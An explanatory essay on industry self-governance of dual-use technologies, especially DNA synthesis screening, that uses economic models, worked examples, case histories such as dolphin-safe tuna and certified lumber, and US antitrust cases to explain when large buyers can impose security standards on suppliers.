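# When Private Security Standards Work: Fixed Costs, Large Buyers and Intelligent Adversaries

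## Private standards and dangerous technologies

When a company that makes synthetic DNA receives an online order from a new customer, no law in most of the world requires it to find out who the customer is or what the sequence could be used to make. The company must decide for itself whether to pay for a check.

Synthetic DNA is a dual-use product, meaning it has civilian uses, such as drug research, but someone could also use it to make a weapon. If the companies that make it agree on how to check their customers, they have a private standard, which is a rule of conduct for companies written and enforced by private bodies rather than the state. Industry self-governance is the broader practice of companies agreeing on rules for a public purpose and enforcing them with little government involvement.

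In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (2012), Stephen Maurer, of the Goldman School of Public Policy in Berkeley, and the economist Sebastian von Engelhardt tried to explain which economic conditions keep an agreement on private security rules stable across a whole industry. They began with the odd fact that some manufacturers of dual-use products had already bound themselves to private rules stronger than official US policy.

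### Slow rules and national borders

Government regulation is the obvious alternative, but American policy on synthetic DNA has developed slowly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) starts its history in 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended attention to the point at which customers order DNA. Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010. In 2024, the White House made research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen their orders. It replaced that framework on November 5, 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in the president's executive order. The new policy still binds only recipients of federal research funds, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Bills before Congress would cover the rest of the market.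 California has gone further with *AB 1864* (2026), reproduced by the legislative tracker GovBuddy, which bars DNA suppliers from selling to customers in the state unless the suppliers follow the 2024 federal framework. Violators face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day.

None of this reaches a supplier abroad that has no American customers. Britain has voluntary guidance, the European Union and New Zealand are still considering mandates, and Mehta and Hopkins list China and India among the large markets with no policy. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that can be identified from public information. That figure counts suppliers, not sales, and some of the others may screen without advertising it. Even so, a buyer who wants to avoid questions could try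 the suppliers with no publicly identifiable screening.

A treaty could in principle close the gap, but it needs the consent of governments whose companies may profit from staying outside it. A private standard can reach any supplier, in any country, that wants to sell to the companies backing it.

### Why one company gains little by acting alone

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a terrorist group buys DNA and releases a virus, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the supplier. Careful screening therefore mostly benefits strangers who pay nothing for it, while the supplier pays the full cost.

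Suppliers that screen orders have to pay for staff and software. They also risk losing customers who prefer faster delivery and minimal review, as *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because companies that skip the checks can undercut those that make them and still benefit from whatever safety the others produce. One company's screening may also add little safety, since an attacker it turns away can try another supplier.

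Suppliers do have some selfish reasons to take care, and *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* models two of them. One is legal liability if the supplier's product leads to a disaster. The other is regulatory backlash, the excessive regulation or public rejection that can follow a disaster and damage a whole industry. Backlash hurts careful and careless companies alike, so each would like the industry to be safe but would rather others paid for it. An agreement that covers every company is therefore worth more to a supplier than its own good conduct.

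### Costs, margins and scale

Maurer and von Engelhardt's answer to this problem depends on how suppliers make money. A supplier's fixed costs, such as its laboratory, its research staff and the years spent winning customers, stay the same however much it sells. Variable costs, such as chemicals and shipping, rise with each sale. The margin on a unit is its price minus its variable cost, and the supplier must cover its fixed costs from the sum of these margins.

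Suppose a DNA laboratory has fixed costs of $2 million a year and variable costs of $60 an order. If it fills 10,000 orders a year, the average cost is $260 an order. The average falls to $100 at 50,000 orders and $80 at 100,000. If the laboratory is then at capacity and further growth requires a second, identical one, the average stops falling. That volume is the minimum efficient scale.

If competition holds the price at $85, the margin is $25 per order and the laboratory needs 80,000 orders to break even. At full capacity, it earns $500,000 a year. Losing a single customer that places 30,000 of those orders would turn that profit into a $250,000 loss. An anchor firm is a buyer so large that losing its orders can ruin a supplier. Anchor firms often sell in an oligopoly, a market in which a few companies make most of the sales and each must watch what the others do.

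### Three older routes to self-governance

Companies governed themselves long before anyone sold DNA. Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science* traces three methods that developed from the late nineteenth century onward.

One kind of private standard arose in markets that worked badly, or could not work at all, without a common standard. Fire insurance is the leading example. National capital markets allowed factory owners to spread the risk of fire, but insurers could not tell what a given owner was doing to prevent fires. The insurers drafted detailed fire codes and hired inspectors, and this work led to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an independent testing service funded by fees from manufacturers. Insurers demanded UL's certificates, so UL had to accommodate manufacturers without losing insurers' trust. It published its reasoning and let the public watch tests. No law required manufacturers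 to use UL, but those that didn't regularly lost market share. Government wrote UL's standards into law decades later.

Telecommunications and electrical equipment have a similar dynamic. Customers want products that work together, so they rush to a technical standard once they expect it to win. Companies that make anything else must then convert or close. Such rules are easy to enforce because a company can hardly survive outside them. They are also narrow, and Maurer observes that early schemes of this type largely ignored social questions. The method would not carry over to weapons, because a synthetic gene works equally well in the customer's laboratory whether or not anyone checked the customer.

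In another method, which political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, companies govern themselves because government requires it or threatens to step in if they do not. People promoting a standard often exaggerated that threat. The method leaves companies little freedom, since a government that cares enough to threaten an industry usually has firm views about what the industry should do. It is also limited by the government's power, so a threat from Washington has little effect on a supplier that Washington cannot regulate.

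The remaining method relies on the power of large companies over the smaller ones they trade with. Maurer finds a medieval precursor in the University of Paris. French kings let the university decide which books to suppress, and it used its buying power to drive uncooperative publishers out of business. The most important early industrial case was the Fashion Originators' Guild of America. Its members made 60 percent of the quality women's wear sold in the United States, and during the Great Depression they announced they would stop selling to "unethical" retailers. At least 12,000 retailers complied, though more than half protested that the guild had coerced them. The guild ran its own system of intellectual property, audited shops at random, and held trials with a right of appeal. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement for violating antitrust law.

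Private standard-setting continued after that ruling, which lawyers and judges found left plenty of room for it. By the late 1980s the United States had somewhere between 25,000 and 50,000 private standards. But the guild shows that a scheme can be effective and still be illegal. It also differed from later schemes in that manufacturers put pressure on the shops they supplied, whereas later it was usually large buyers who put pressure on their suppliers, as the University of Paris had.

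### Global supply chains and the three conditions

From the 1980s, large Western retailers and manufacturers extended their supply chains around the world, using contracts and inspections to hold distant suppliers to agreed prices and quantities. A company that can inspect a cannery for quality can also inspect it for other things, and companies began to use these systems for purposes only loosely connected with profit. Maurer's *The New Self-Governance* examines six of the best-studied resulting standards, which cover coffee, dolphin-safe tuna, fisheries, lumber, food processing and artificial DNA.

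Maurer gave the simplest version of his explanation in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, an August 2014 essay for The Regulatory Review. He wrote that self-governance "only seems to work when three conditions are present": big customers, suppliers with high fixed costs, and thin supplier margins. A supplier in that position cannot survive without its largest buyers, so it will accept a costly rule to keep them. The buyers need not all agree. Once those in favor account for a large enough share of demand, a supplier that sells only to the dissenters loses money. Maurer compared this to a rough political constitution in which big customers vote and the losing side must comply or leave the industry.

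He argued that private initiatives can work, citing a 97 percent worldwide fall in dolphin deaths from tuna fishing and European food standards that had changed how farmers worked from Africa to Australia. The fall in dolphin deaths may not be due to private initiatives alone, because American diplomacy and legislation were pushing fishing fleets in the same direction.

An industry could also meet all three conditions and still do nothing. Maurer found the conditions by looking at existing initiatives, most of which had achieved something. Such a sample can show that successful schemes share these features, but not how many industries have the same features and no standard. The formal economics fills part of that gap by explaining how big customers could force a rule through, but it leaves open whether they would want to.

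Maurer later distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks. In most industries the danger is an accident, and a company that sells twice as much runs roughly twice the risk. But a terrorist group needs to obtain the right DNA only once, so each supplier takes on the risk as soon as it opens for business, whatever its sales. The risk therefore behaves like another fixed cost. Because high fixed costs make suppliers dependent on large buyers, Maurer concluded that malicious threats make private standards easier to organize.

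### A different list of causes

Not everyone who has studied these episodes puts market structure at the center. Jia Yuan Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a review that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2021, looked for past efforts that resembled the situation of AI developers and settled on six. They include the physicists who tried to keep nuclear research from Nazi Germany, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and the DNA manufacturers. Loke names five factors that seemed to make an effort more likely:

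- the risk is salient, usually because of some recent event;
- government looks ready to step in;
- the field or industry is small;
- gatekeepers, such as journals or large consumer-facing companies, lend support;
- so do scientists with strong credentials.

Physicists' efforts to keep fission research secret show how such factors can work without a market. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, then relatively obscure, asked colleagues to withhold results on uranium fission. Maurer recounts that Frédéric Joliot, a Nobel laureate in Paris who worried above all that others would publish if he did not, published in April, and the Columbia University group followed. The US War Department later refused to impose censorship and told the scientists to do it themselves. In 1940 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences finally succeeded by persuading journal editors to send it fission papers before printing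 them. By then France had fallen, and everyone accepted that the risk was real. Nearly all nuclear physics papers also passed through one journal, *Physical Review*, so a few editors could stop almost all of them.

Loke found 20 initial leads through internet searches, a skim of the literature and conversations with colleagues. Loke spent one to two hours on each and scored it as high, moderate or low on three criteria: whether private actors led it, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Loke called these ratings "uncertain and highly subjective," and used them along with intuition to shortlist seven leads, then dropped one for lack of information. Several of the remaining six come from biology, which makes it hard to say how far the factors generalize.

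The review also draws on Maurer, whose book Loke consulted more than any other source, so their agreement on points such as the importance of large pharmaceutical companies in the DNA market adds little new evidence. Much of the difference between their conclusions comes from the choice of cases. Loke excluded forestry and food schemes because they did not involve a technology, but buyer power is best documented in those industries. Several of the cases Loke included concern scientists and journals, to whom fixed costs and margins hardly apply.

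The lists also cover somewhat different stages. A frightening event or a threat of regulation helps explain why people start talking about a standard, while Maurer's conditions concern what happens next, when some companies refuse to join. Both kinds of cause may have been at work among the DNA manufacturers, the one group that appears on both lists. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) reports that American companies began exploring screening some 20 years ago at least partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned. That motive looks like the shadow of hierarchy. Loke also counts the industry's small size in its favor, since four companies controlled 80 percent of the market. That concentration doesn't quite fit Maurer's picture of weak suppliers facing powerful buyers, although four companies can still compete hard enough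 on price to keep margins thin.

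## How large buyers impose a standard on their suppliers

Suppliers usually refuse to join a standard because joining costs money, so a buyer that wants them to join has to make refusing more expensive than joining.

### Moving the orders

Large buyers often have the means to impose a standard on their suppliers before they take any interest in a public purpose. Maurer describes "preferred supplier" agreements, in which a supplier makes deep concessions on price and quality in return for a steady flow of orders. The buyer can cancel if the supplier fails to perform, and it can use the same power to enforce a rule about screening customers or protecting dolphins.

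A hypothetical market shows how a cancellation affects a buyer and its supplier. Buyers place 100,000 orders a year, split equally among three suppliers. Each supplier has fixed costs of $3 million a year and earns $100 per order above its variable cost, so it needs 30,000 orders to break even. With 33,333 orders, each makes a profit of about $333,000.

Suppose an anchor firm that places 10,000 orders a year with one supplier moves them to the other two. The first supplier drops to 23,333 orders, and its profit turns into a loss of about $667,000. The anchor firm has to negotiate new contracts and may pay slightly more. If its price rises by $5 an order, the move costs it $50,000 a year, while the supplier's annual profit falls by $1 million. The supplier therefore has good reason to believe a threat to move the orders.

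Losing orders also raises the fixed cost per order, from $90 at 33,333 orders to almost $129 at 23,333. A supplier that raises its price to cover the difference will probably lose more customers, and Maurer notes that some suppliers in this position leave the industry.

Thin margins also limit what buyers can demand. The supplier in this example could absorb a rule costing up to $10 an order before its profit disappeared. If a rule cost more, suppliers would have to raise their prices, so buyers would pay for much of it. Engelhardt and Maurer assume free entry among suppliers in their model, so any change in suppliers' costs shows up in the price. They also expect suppliers to charge different customers different prices, which would let companies that want a strict standard subsidize those that do not.

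### The single-homing clause

If a buyer asks only for its own goods to be made under the standard, the supplier might run two operations, a careful one for that buyer and a careless one for everybody else. This would satisfy a buyer concerned only with the quality of its own deliveries. It does little for a drug company worried about bioterrorism, because an attacker can order from the careless operation, and the regulatory backlash after an attack would still affect the drug company.

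Large buyers can use a single-homing clause, which requires a supplier to apply the standard to all its customers. Engelhardt and Maurer report that such clauses are common where well-known companies fear being linked to unethical suppliers, as in pharmaceuticals, coffee and clothing.

A single-homing clause forces a supplier to choose between buyers who require the standard and less demanding buyers, which greatly raises the number of orders needed to make serving the second group worthwhile. Suppose a supplier that already follows the standard could open a separate lax line for an extra $200,000 a year. At $100 an order, 2,000 orders from less demanding buyers would pay for it. Under the clause, the supplier would need 30,000 of those orders, because they would have to support the whole company.

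Some suppliers follow the strict rule for all their customers even when no contract clause requires it, because running one process is cheaper than running two. Maurer says this happened with tuna, where economies of scale made it cheaper to apply the higher standard to the whole catch.

### Why buyers who prefer a lax standard cannot do the same

A buyer that prefers a lower standard can also write a single-homing clause and refuse to deal with any supplier that follows the strict standard. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* states in Proposition 7 that big buyers may be able to use the clause to enforce their preferred higher standard on an entire industry, and its argument for the proposition explains why smaller buyers cannot enforce a lower one.

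Engelhardt and Maurer imagine two buyers, each a monopolist in its own market. The larger one has more to lose from a disaster and wants the strict standard, while the smaller one wants the lax standard. Each announces that it will buy only from suppliers that apply its preferred standard to every transaction. At the start, all suppliers apply the strict standard, so the larger buyer spreads its orders among them and the smaller buyer buys nothing.

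Suppose one supplier switches from the strict standard to the lax one. It would lose all its orders from the larger buyer and become the only company able to serve the smaller one. Engelhardt and Maurer assume that the new orders would fully replace the old ones, which favors switching. The switch would still fail, because a lax supplier in their model needs more orders than a strict one to cover its costs.

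The reason lies in their cost function. A supplier filling *x* orders under a standard of strictness *r* has production costs of ½*rx*². It also faces an expected liability *e*, meaning the damages it would owe after a disaster, weighted by the chance that it will have to pay them. Its average cost is therefore *rx*/2 + *e*/*x*, which is lowest at

*x* = √(2*e*/*r*).

This is the supplier's minimum efficient scale. If *r* falls by half and *e* stays the same, the scale rises by 41 percent. But *e* is likely to rise as well, since weaker checks make a disaster more probable. If *e* doubles while *r* falls by half, the scale doubles. Competition holds the price at marginal cost, the cost of filling one more order, so a supplier below its minimum efficient scale loses money. The orders that kept the supplier profitable under the strict standard may no longer be enough. If another supplier also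 switches, the two share the smaller buyer's orders and both do worse.

If the smaller buyer insists on the lax standard, it will find no supplier. Everyone in the market can work this out, so its threat is not credible, and it accepts the strict product. The larger buyer can easily carry out its threat by dividing a defecting supplier's orders among the remaining suppliers or giving them to a newcomer.

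The smaller buyer needs only one lax supplier and gains from everyone else's precautions without paying for them, so it has no reason to push the whole industry toward laxity. For the larger buyer, every lax supplier adds to the risk of a disaster, which gives it a reason to insist that the rule cover every supplier.

The paper does not establish Proposition 7 as a general law. It is marked "Work in Progress," and it supports the proposition with a diagram of one case, in which the lax supplier's costs stay above the demand left to it. Engelhardt and Maurer left it to later versions to determine when a market settles on uniformly strict, uniformly lax or mixed standards. Expected liability is the only cost in the diagram that does not grow with sales, and this depends on the danger being an attack rather than an accident. The diagram omits ordinary fixed costs such as laboratories and staff.

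Engelhardt and Maurer's assumption about price is also open to question. The only supplier serving a group of buyers would normally charge them more than marginal cost. They rule this out by assuming that a newcomer could always enter and undercut that supplier, but a newcomer would need enough orders to cover its own costs. If the smaller buyer dislikes the strict standard enough, it may pay enough to keep a lax supplier in business.

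### Critical mass

A simpler calculation, based on ordinary fixed costs, gives the share of demand that strict buyers need. In the invented market, a lax supplier must fill 30,000 of the 100,000 orders to break even. If strict buyers control 75 percent of demand, they leave 25,000 orders, and a lax supplier that fills them all loses $500,000 a year. If strict buyers control only 60 percent, they leave 40,000 orders, and a lax supplier that fills them all earns $1 million. The lax supplier breaks even when strict buyers control 70 percent. This share is the critical mass, which strict buyers must exceed to impose the standard.

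In general, let *F* be a lax supplier's yearly fixed cost, *m* its margin per order and *Q* the total number of orders a year. The supplier needs *F*/*m* orders. Buyers who want the standard can impose it if their share of demand is greater than

1 − *F*/(*mQ*).

The table shows how the answer changes when one of the three quantities changes.

| Invented market | Fixed cost | Margin per order | Orders a year | Orders a lax supplier needs | Share strict buyers must exceed |
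|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $3 million | $100 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 70% |
| Low fixed cost | $0.5 million | $100 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| Rich margin | $3 million | $300 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Thinner margin | $3 million | $50 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40% |
| Larger market | $3 million | $100 | 500,000 | 30,000 | 94% |

If the fixed cost is $0.5 million, a few customers who don't care about the standard can keep a lax supplier in business. Market growth also makes it easier for a lax supplier to survive. If the market grows fivefold and the cost of setting up a supplier stays the same, such customers can support one with only 6 percent of demand. Buyers who could impose a standard on a young industry may therefore find it harder to maintain as the industry grows.

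The margin in the formula should be the highest one a lax supplier could earn. That margin depends partly on the cost of the standard, so more expensive standards require larger coalitions of strict buyers. Suppose the standard costs $20 an order and raises the market price by the same amount. A lax supplier can then charge up to $20 more without losing its customers. At a margin of $120, it needs only 25,000 orders, so the strict buyers must control more than 75 percent of demand.

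A supplier that has already paid for its laboratory may keep serving lax buyers at a loss until the equipment wears out, as long as those buyers cover its running costs. A coalition of strict buyers just above the threshold can also fail if one member leaves. If strict buyers control 72 percent of orders and a member with 5 percent leaves, their share falls to 67 percent. The other 33,000 orders are enough for a lax supplier to earn $300,000 a year.

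*Q* has to include every customer the supplier can reach, even those in countries where no buyer cares about the standard. The tuna industry shows how much difference this makes.

### Tuna: 84 percent of one market

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim with dolphins. Fishing crews learned to look for the dolphins, chase them with speedboats and close a purse seine, a large net that draws shut at the bottom, around both dolphins and tuna. Many dolphins got tangled and drowned. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimated peak of 550,000 dolphin deaths in 1961.

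In 1987 an activist working undercover on a Panamanian boat filmed dolphins being killed, and American television showed the footage. A consumer boycott followed. According to Reason's *Sorry, Charley* (1990), Americans were eating more tuna every year, but the canning companies worried that the boycott was slowing their sales growth. On April 12, 1990, H.J. Heinz, which owned StarKist, announced that within three months it would sell only dolphin-safe tuna. Danaher and Mark recount that its two main rivals, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, made the same pledge within hours.

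The three companies had 84 percent of the American canned tuna market. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service concludes that their decision determined the outcome for the whole market. For a time, shops sold both kinds of tuna, and the dolphin-safe kind sold for $400 a ton more. Most American boats moved to the western Pacific, where tuna and dolphins do not swim together. Tuna caught by the old method soon almost disappeared from American shops.

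That fits the formula, since the remaining 16 percent of American demand was apparently too little to sustain a separate supply. This is only a rough test, because a precise one would require the fishing boats' fixed costs and margins. American law also pushed the same way, defining "dolphin-safe" in 1990 and banning the sale of other tuna in 1992.

The canners changed what Americans bought, but buyers elsewhere still accepted tuna caught with dolphins, and their demand was enough to keep boats from other countries catching it. Americans ate about half the world's canned tuna, so 84 percent of American sales was roughly 42 percent of the world total. Ballance and colleagues report that in 2018 the method still produced about 61 percent of the yellowfin that purse-seine boats caught in the eastern Pacific. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, the international body that manages the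 fishery, recently reported a five-year average of 10,231 dolphin sets a year (a set is one casting of the net around a school) and an average of 813 dolphin deaths a year.

Dolphin deaths nevertheless fell by more than 99 percent from their peak. They had already fallen to about 20,000 a year by 1980, a decade before the canners' pledges, though they rose above 100,000 in 1986. Ballance and colleagues attribute the largest gains to better nets and fishing techniques, such as reversing the boat so that the edge of the net sinks and the dolphins can escape. They also credit a 1992 agreement among fishing countries that gave each boat a limit on dolphin deaths. A boat that reached its limit had to stop setting nets on dolphins. Buyer pressure contributed indirectly, because those countries wanted their tuna back in the American market.

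Maurer gives the government a smaller role, arguing that industry practice did not seem to change after the World Trade Organization struck down the American standard in 2012. But the United States kept its rules and revised them several times, the WTO eventually accepted them, and the original definition of dolphin-safe stayed in force. A better sign of the canners' independence came in 1997, when Congress moved to allow the label on tuna caught in nets around dolphins as long as no dolphins died. The major canners pledged to stick to the older, stricter definition. A federal court prevented the new definition from taking lasting effect.

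### Lumber: a quarter of the market

The campaign for certified lumber also began with environmental groups pressuring famous brands, but it reached a much smaller share of demand. After talks on a treaty to protect tropical forests collapsed in 1992, the conservation group WWF organized the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to write rules for logging and certify forests that followed them. Activists then tried to shame large retailers into buying from those forests.

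Imposing a standard through large buyers worked well in home improvement, where a few chains make most of the sales. In 1999 Home Depot announced a "long-term intention" to move its entire inventory to suppliers meeting requirements that only the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) standard then satisfied, and other chains soon made similar announcements. Maurer reports that by 2002, buyers representing about a quarter of the American lumber market had expressed a preference for FSC wood. Homebuilding is more competitive, and builders kept buying from small landowners at the lowest price they could find.

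A quarter of demand is a critical mass only if a supplier that ignores the standard cannot survive on the other three-quarters. That might be true in an industry with one enormous plant, but it is not true of small landowners, who can sell timber in modest quantities. The chains could change the behavior of large timber companies such as Weyerhaeuser, which sold to them, but landowners who sold to builders had no orders from the chains to lose. The chains had also expressed preferences and intentions, which put less pressure on a supplier than a canceled contract.

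Timber producers responded by setting up their own certification bodies, which together covered about twice as much forest as the FSC. When Maurer wrote, roughly 10 percent of the world's forests fell under at least one standard. He estimates that compliance can cost up to 10 percent of revenue, which would give an uncertified landowner a considerable advantage with any buyer who looked only at price. When a certified forest produces less timber, uncertified land usually makes up the difference.

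The contrast supports Maurer's emphasis on concentrated buyers, but the two industries also differ in how much pressure consumers put on them. A tuna canner puts its brand on every can, so shoppers who object to its practices can avoid it. Few homebuyers ask where the studs came from, so builders may have had little interest in certified wood even if a few large companies had dominated their industry.

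### Where buyers lose their leverage

Large buyers can sponsor a standard without doing much to sustain it, as happened in the coffee industry. In 2001 Kraft, Nestlé, Sara Lee, Tchibo and the German government began work on a common code setting minimum standards for the whole industry. Growers feared that they would pay for the changes and then find too few buyers for the compliant coffee. They were largely right, because Western companies' demand came to only about one-fifth of the supply. Although the buyers were large, they ordered too little compliant coffee to gain much leverage from threatening to withdraw their orders. Maurer suggests that growers could stop investing in compliance and let it lapse.

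A buyer may also lose leverage if suppliers can cheaply keep two grades of product apart. The tuna agreement has its own dolphin-safe label, which a boat can earn for part of a trip's catch. The crew stores the qualifying tuna in one well and the rest in another, and paperwork follows each batch to market. The American label requires that a boat not set its nets on dolphins at any point in the trip. That rule works somewhat like a single-homing clause, although it covers only one voyage, not the boat owner's whole business.

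After the mad cow scandals of the 1990s, European supermarkets adopted different safety standards, and their food suppliers had to maintain duplicate facilities. This raised the supermarkets' own costs, and the chains began to merge their standards. When a second production line is that expensive, suppliers have a reason to use one standard for all their customers.

High profit margins weaken the buyers' leverage. A lax supplier needs fewer orders, as the table shows, and every supplier can more easily absorb the loss of a large buyer. If each supplier in the invented market earned $300 an order, its yearly profit would be about $7 million. Losing an anchor firm's 10,000 orders would cost it $3 million, but it would still be profitable and could reasonably refuse the rule.

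A buyer's influence also depends on its size relative to the supplier. If a supplier fills 50,000 orders a year and no customer places more than 500, losing any one customer reduces its orders by at most 1 percent. The customers could act together, but hundreds of small companies would have to agree, and each would be better off leaving the work to the others. Suppliers that are much larger than their customers may impose rules themselves, as the Fashion Originators' Guild did. The Guild's case also shows how the law may treat any group of companies that tries to use this kind of power.

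### The antitrust limit

The guild boycotted "unethical" retailers, which were shops that sold cheap copies of its members' designs. Neither patents nor copyrights protected those designs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Fashion Originators Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the guild listed cooperating retailers on white cards and the others on red cards, and sent both sets to its 176 manufacturers. A manufacturer that sold to a red-carded shop faced a heavy fine.

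The guild's 60 percent share covered only garments wholesaling at $10.75 or more. Its 1936 share of garments wholesaling at $6.75 or more was more than 38 percent. Most shops had to stock some of the members' products to stay competitive. A group of textile makers allied with the guild sold cloth only to garment makers that agreed to sell only to cooperating retailers. Like a single-homing clause, these agreements governed a company's dealings with others as well as with the company that demanded them.

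The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the guild (*Trade Restraints*, Michigan Law Review). It held that the agreements limited where manufacturers could sell and where shops could buy. It did not matter that the guild had not fixed prices or achieved a complete monopoly. The Court also held that the Federal Trade Commission was entitled to exclude the guild's evidence that its boycott was a reasonable defense against the harm caused by copying. Even if copying was illegal under state law, the members had no right to combine privately to suppress it.

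Later courts applied this approach to other group boycotts. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the Supreme Court condemned an alleged agreement among appliance makers, distributors and a department-store chain to cut off one small shop, without asking whether the public had suffered. Such conduct is called illegal per se, meaning that courts will not consider justifications for it. From the 1980s the Court narrowed the category. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it said the per se rule had generally been limited to cases in which companies with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Courts judge most other joint refusals to deal under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

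Joint standards usually get this more lenient treatment because a good standard can help buyers compare products or make products work together. Companies that write a standard can still break the law if they use it to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to grant them antitrust immunity. A 2004 statute guarantees standards organizations the rule of reason and can reduce the damages they face, but these protections do not cover the companies taking part.

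A security standard backed by large buyers falls somewhere between these cases. It is easier to defend than a campaign against cheap dresses because its purpose is to prevent misuse. But a single-homing clause takes lax suppliers away from buyers who want them, and some of those buyers may compete with the anchor firms. The need for a critical mass adds to the legal risk, because a coalition controlling more than 70 percent of demand may be large enough to impose a standard, but a court could treat that share as evidence of market power.

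The companies also cannot count on safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court answered that the rule of reason concerns effects on competition, so an industry cannot defend itself by arguing that competition is harmful. Anchor firms would probably have to show that their standard left suppliers free to compete on price and choose how to comply.

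Maurer considers the doctrine confused and thinks it discourages companies that might otherwise support self-governance. He thinks judges should normally accept a standard that sets a neutral goal, such as fewer dolphin deaths, and lets each company decide how to meet it. He would reserve closer scrutiny for standards that favor a particular technology or require fees that change companies' prices.

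Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately. Antitrust law's rules on boycotts apply to agreements, and a company acting alone is generally free to choose its suppliers. Heinz surprised its competitors by announcing its tuna policy first, and the other canners copied it the same day. Copying a rival's public announcement is not in itself an agreement. But one company has to be willing to go first, before it knows whether enough others will follow to reach the critical mass.

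## What changes when the threat is an intelligent adversary

The risk of an accident grows with a supplier's sales, but the risk of a deliberate attack does not. If drug companies doubled their orders, the number of terrorists trying to buy DNA would stay the same. Engelhardt and Maurer build their model on this assumption.

### Risk as a fixed cost

In their model, each supplier's expected liability is

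*e* = *ρ*(*r*)*L*/*m*.

*L* is the total cost of a disaster to society, and *r* is the strictness of the standard. *ρ*(*r*) is the probability of a disaster, which falls as the standard gets stricter, though each further tightening lowers it less than the last. *m* is the number of suppliers (in the critical mass formula, *m* was the margin). The formula applies when courts make the supplier that sold the DNA pay for the entire disaster. It does not include the supplier's own sales, so a company with 500 orders a year has the same expected liability as one with 50,000.

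Engelhardt and Maurer divide by *m* because they expect attackers to choose suppliers at random when every supplier applies the same standard. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and, with three strict suppliers, the chance of one is 3 in 100,000 each year. The expected cost is $300,000 a year, or $100,000 for each supplier.

If one supplier becomes lax, attackers have a reason to prefer it. If they all find it and the yearly chance of a disaster rises to 1 in 5,000, the expected cost becomes $2 million a year, and the lax supplier bears all of it.

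That liability makes a lax supplier harder to sustain. In the invented market of 100,000 orders, a lax supplier with fixed costs of $3 million and a margin of $100 needed 30,000 orders, so the critical mass was 70 percent. The liability adds $2 million to its costs, so it now needs 50,000 orders, and the critical mass falls to 50 percent. If attackers still chose at random among the three suppliers, only a third of them would reach the lax one. Its liability would then be about $667,000 and the critical mass about 63 percent.

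An accident risk of $20 per order would also come to $2 million if one company filled all 100,000 orders. But it would cut the lax supplier's margin to $80, so the supplier would need 37,500 orders and the critical mass would be 62.5 percent. With 37,500 orders, the risk would cost the supplier only $750,000 a year. A supplier's accident risk grows with its orders, but even a small supplier can bear the whole of an attack risk. This supports Maurer's claim about malicious threats. The size of the risk matters too, though, since an accident risk of $40 per order would also bring the critical mass down to 50 percent.

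### When nobody collects the damages

A lax supplier will ignore the $2 million if it never expects to pay. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, explains in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer without good records. Suppliers also consider the risk small because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Even a well-funded investigation can take a long time to find the source of an attack. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) recounts that after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, experts needed many months to work out which bag had held the bomb and where it came from.

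A supplier may also be unable to pay the damages. If the company is worth $5 million, its owners can lose only $5 million in a $10 billion disaster. A 1 in 5,000 chance of that loss each year costs them $1,000 a year on average, the same as the margin on ten orders. The critical mass therefore stays at almost exactly 70 percent, as it would if courts never collected damages.

Compulsory insurance could restore much of the effect. Engelhardt and Maurer suggest treating *e* as an insurance premium, and an insurer covering the full damage would charge the lax supplier about $2 million a year. Without compulsory insurance, anchor firms may still have a reason to demand a standard, because they fear the regulatory backlash from an attack, but the threat doesn't reduce the share of demand they need to impose one.

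### Displacement and the weakest supplier

Attackers who seek out a lax supplier may raise its costs, but they also defeat the other suppliers' precautions. This move from a well-protected supplier to a less protected one is called displacement. If two of three suppliers turn an attacker away and the third fills the order, the first two have paid for checks that did not prevent the attack.

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), analyzes this kind of problem using categories that Jack Hirshleifer studied in 1983. He imagines a city defended by a wall. Safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength comes from the combined work of all its builders. It depends on the weakest link if each builder is responsible for one stretch and the enemy can cross at the lowest point, and on the best shot if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.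 DNA screening is a weakest-link problem when an attacker can find the laxest supplier.

Varian gives each party a payoff of

*P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*,

where *x* is the party's effort, *c* is the cost of each unit of effort and *v* is what the party gains if the system holds. *P* is the probability that it holds, which depends on *F*. In the weakest-link case, *F* is the smallest effort anyone makes. Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how safe everyone is.

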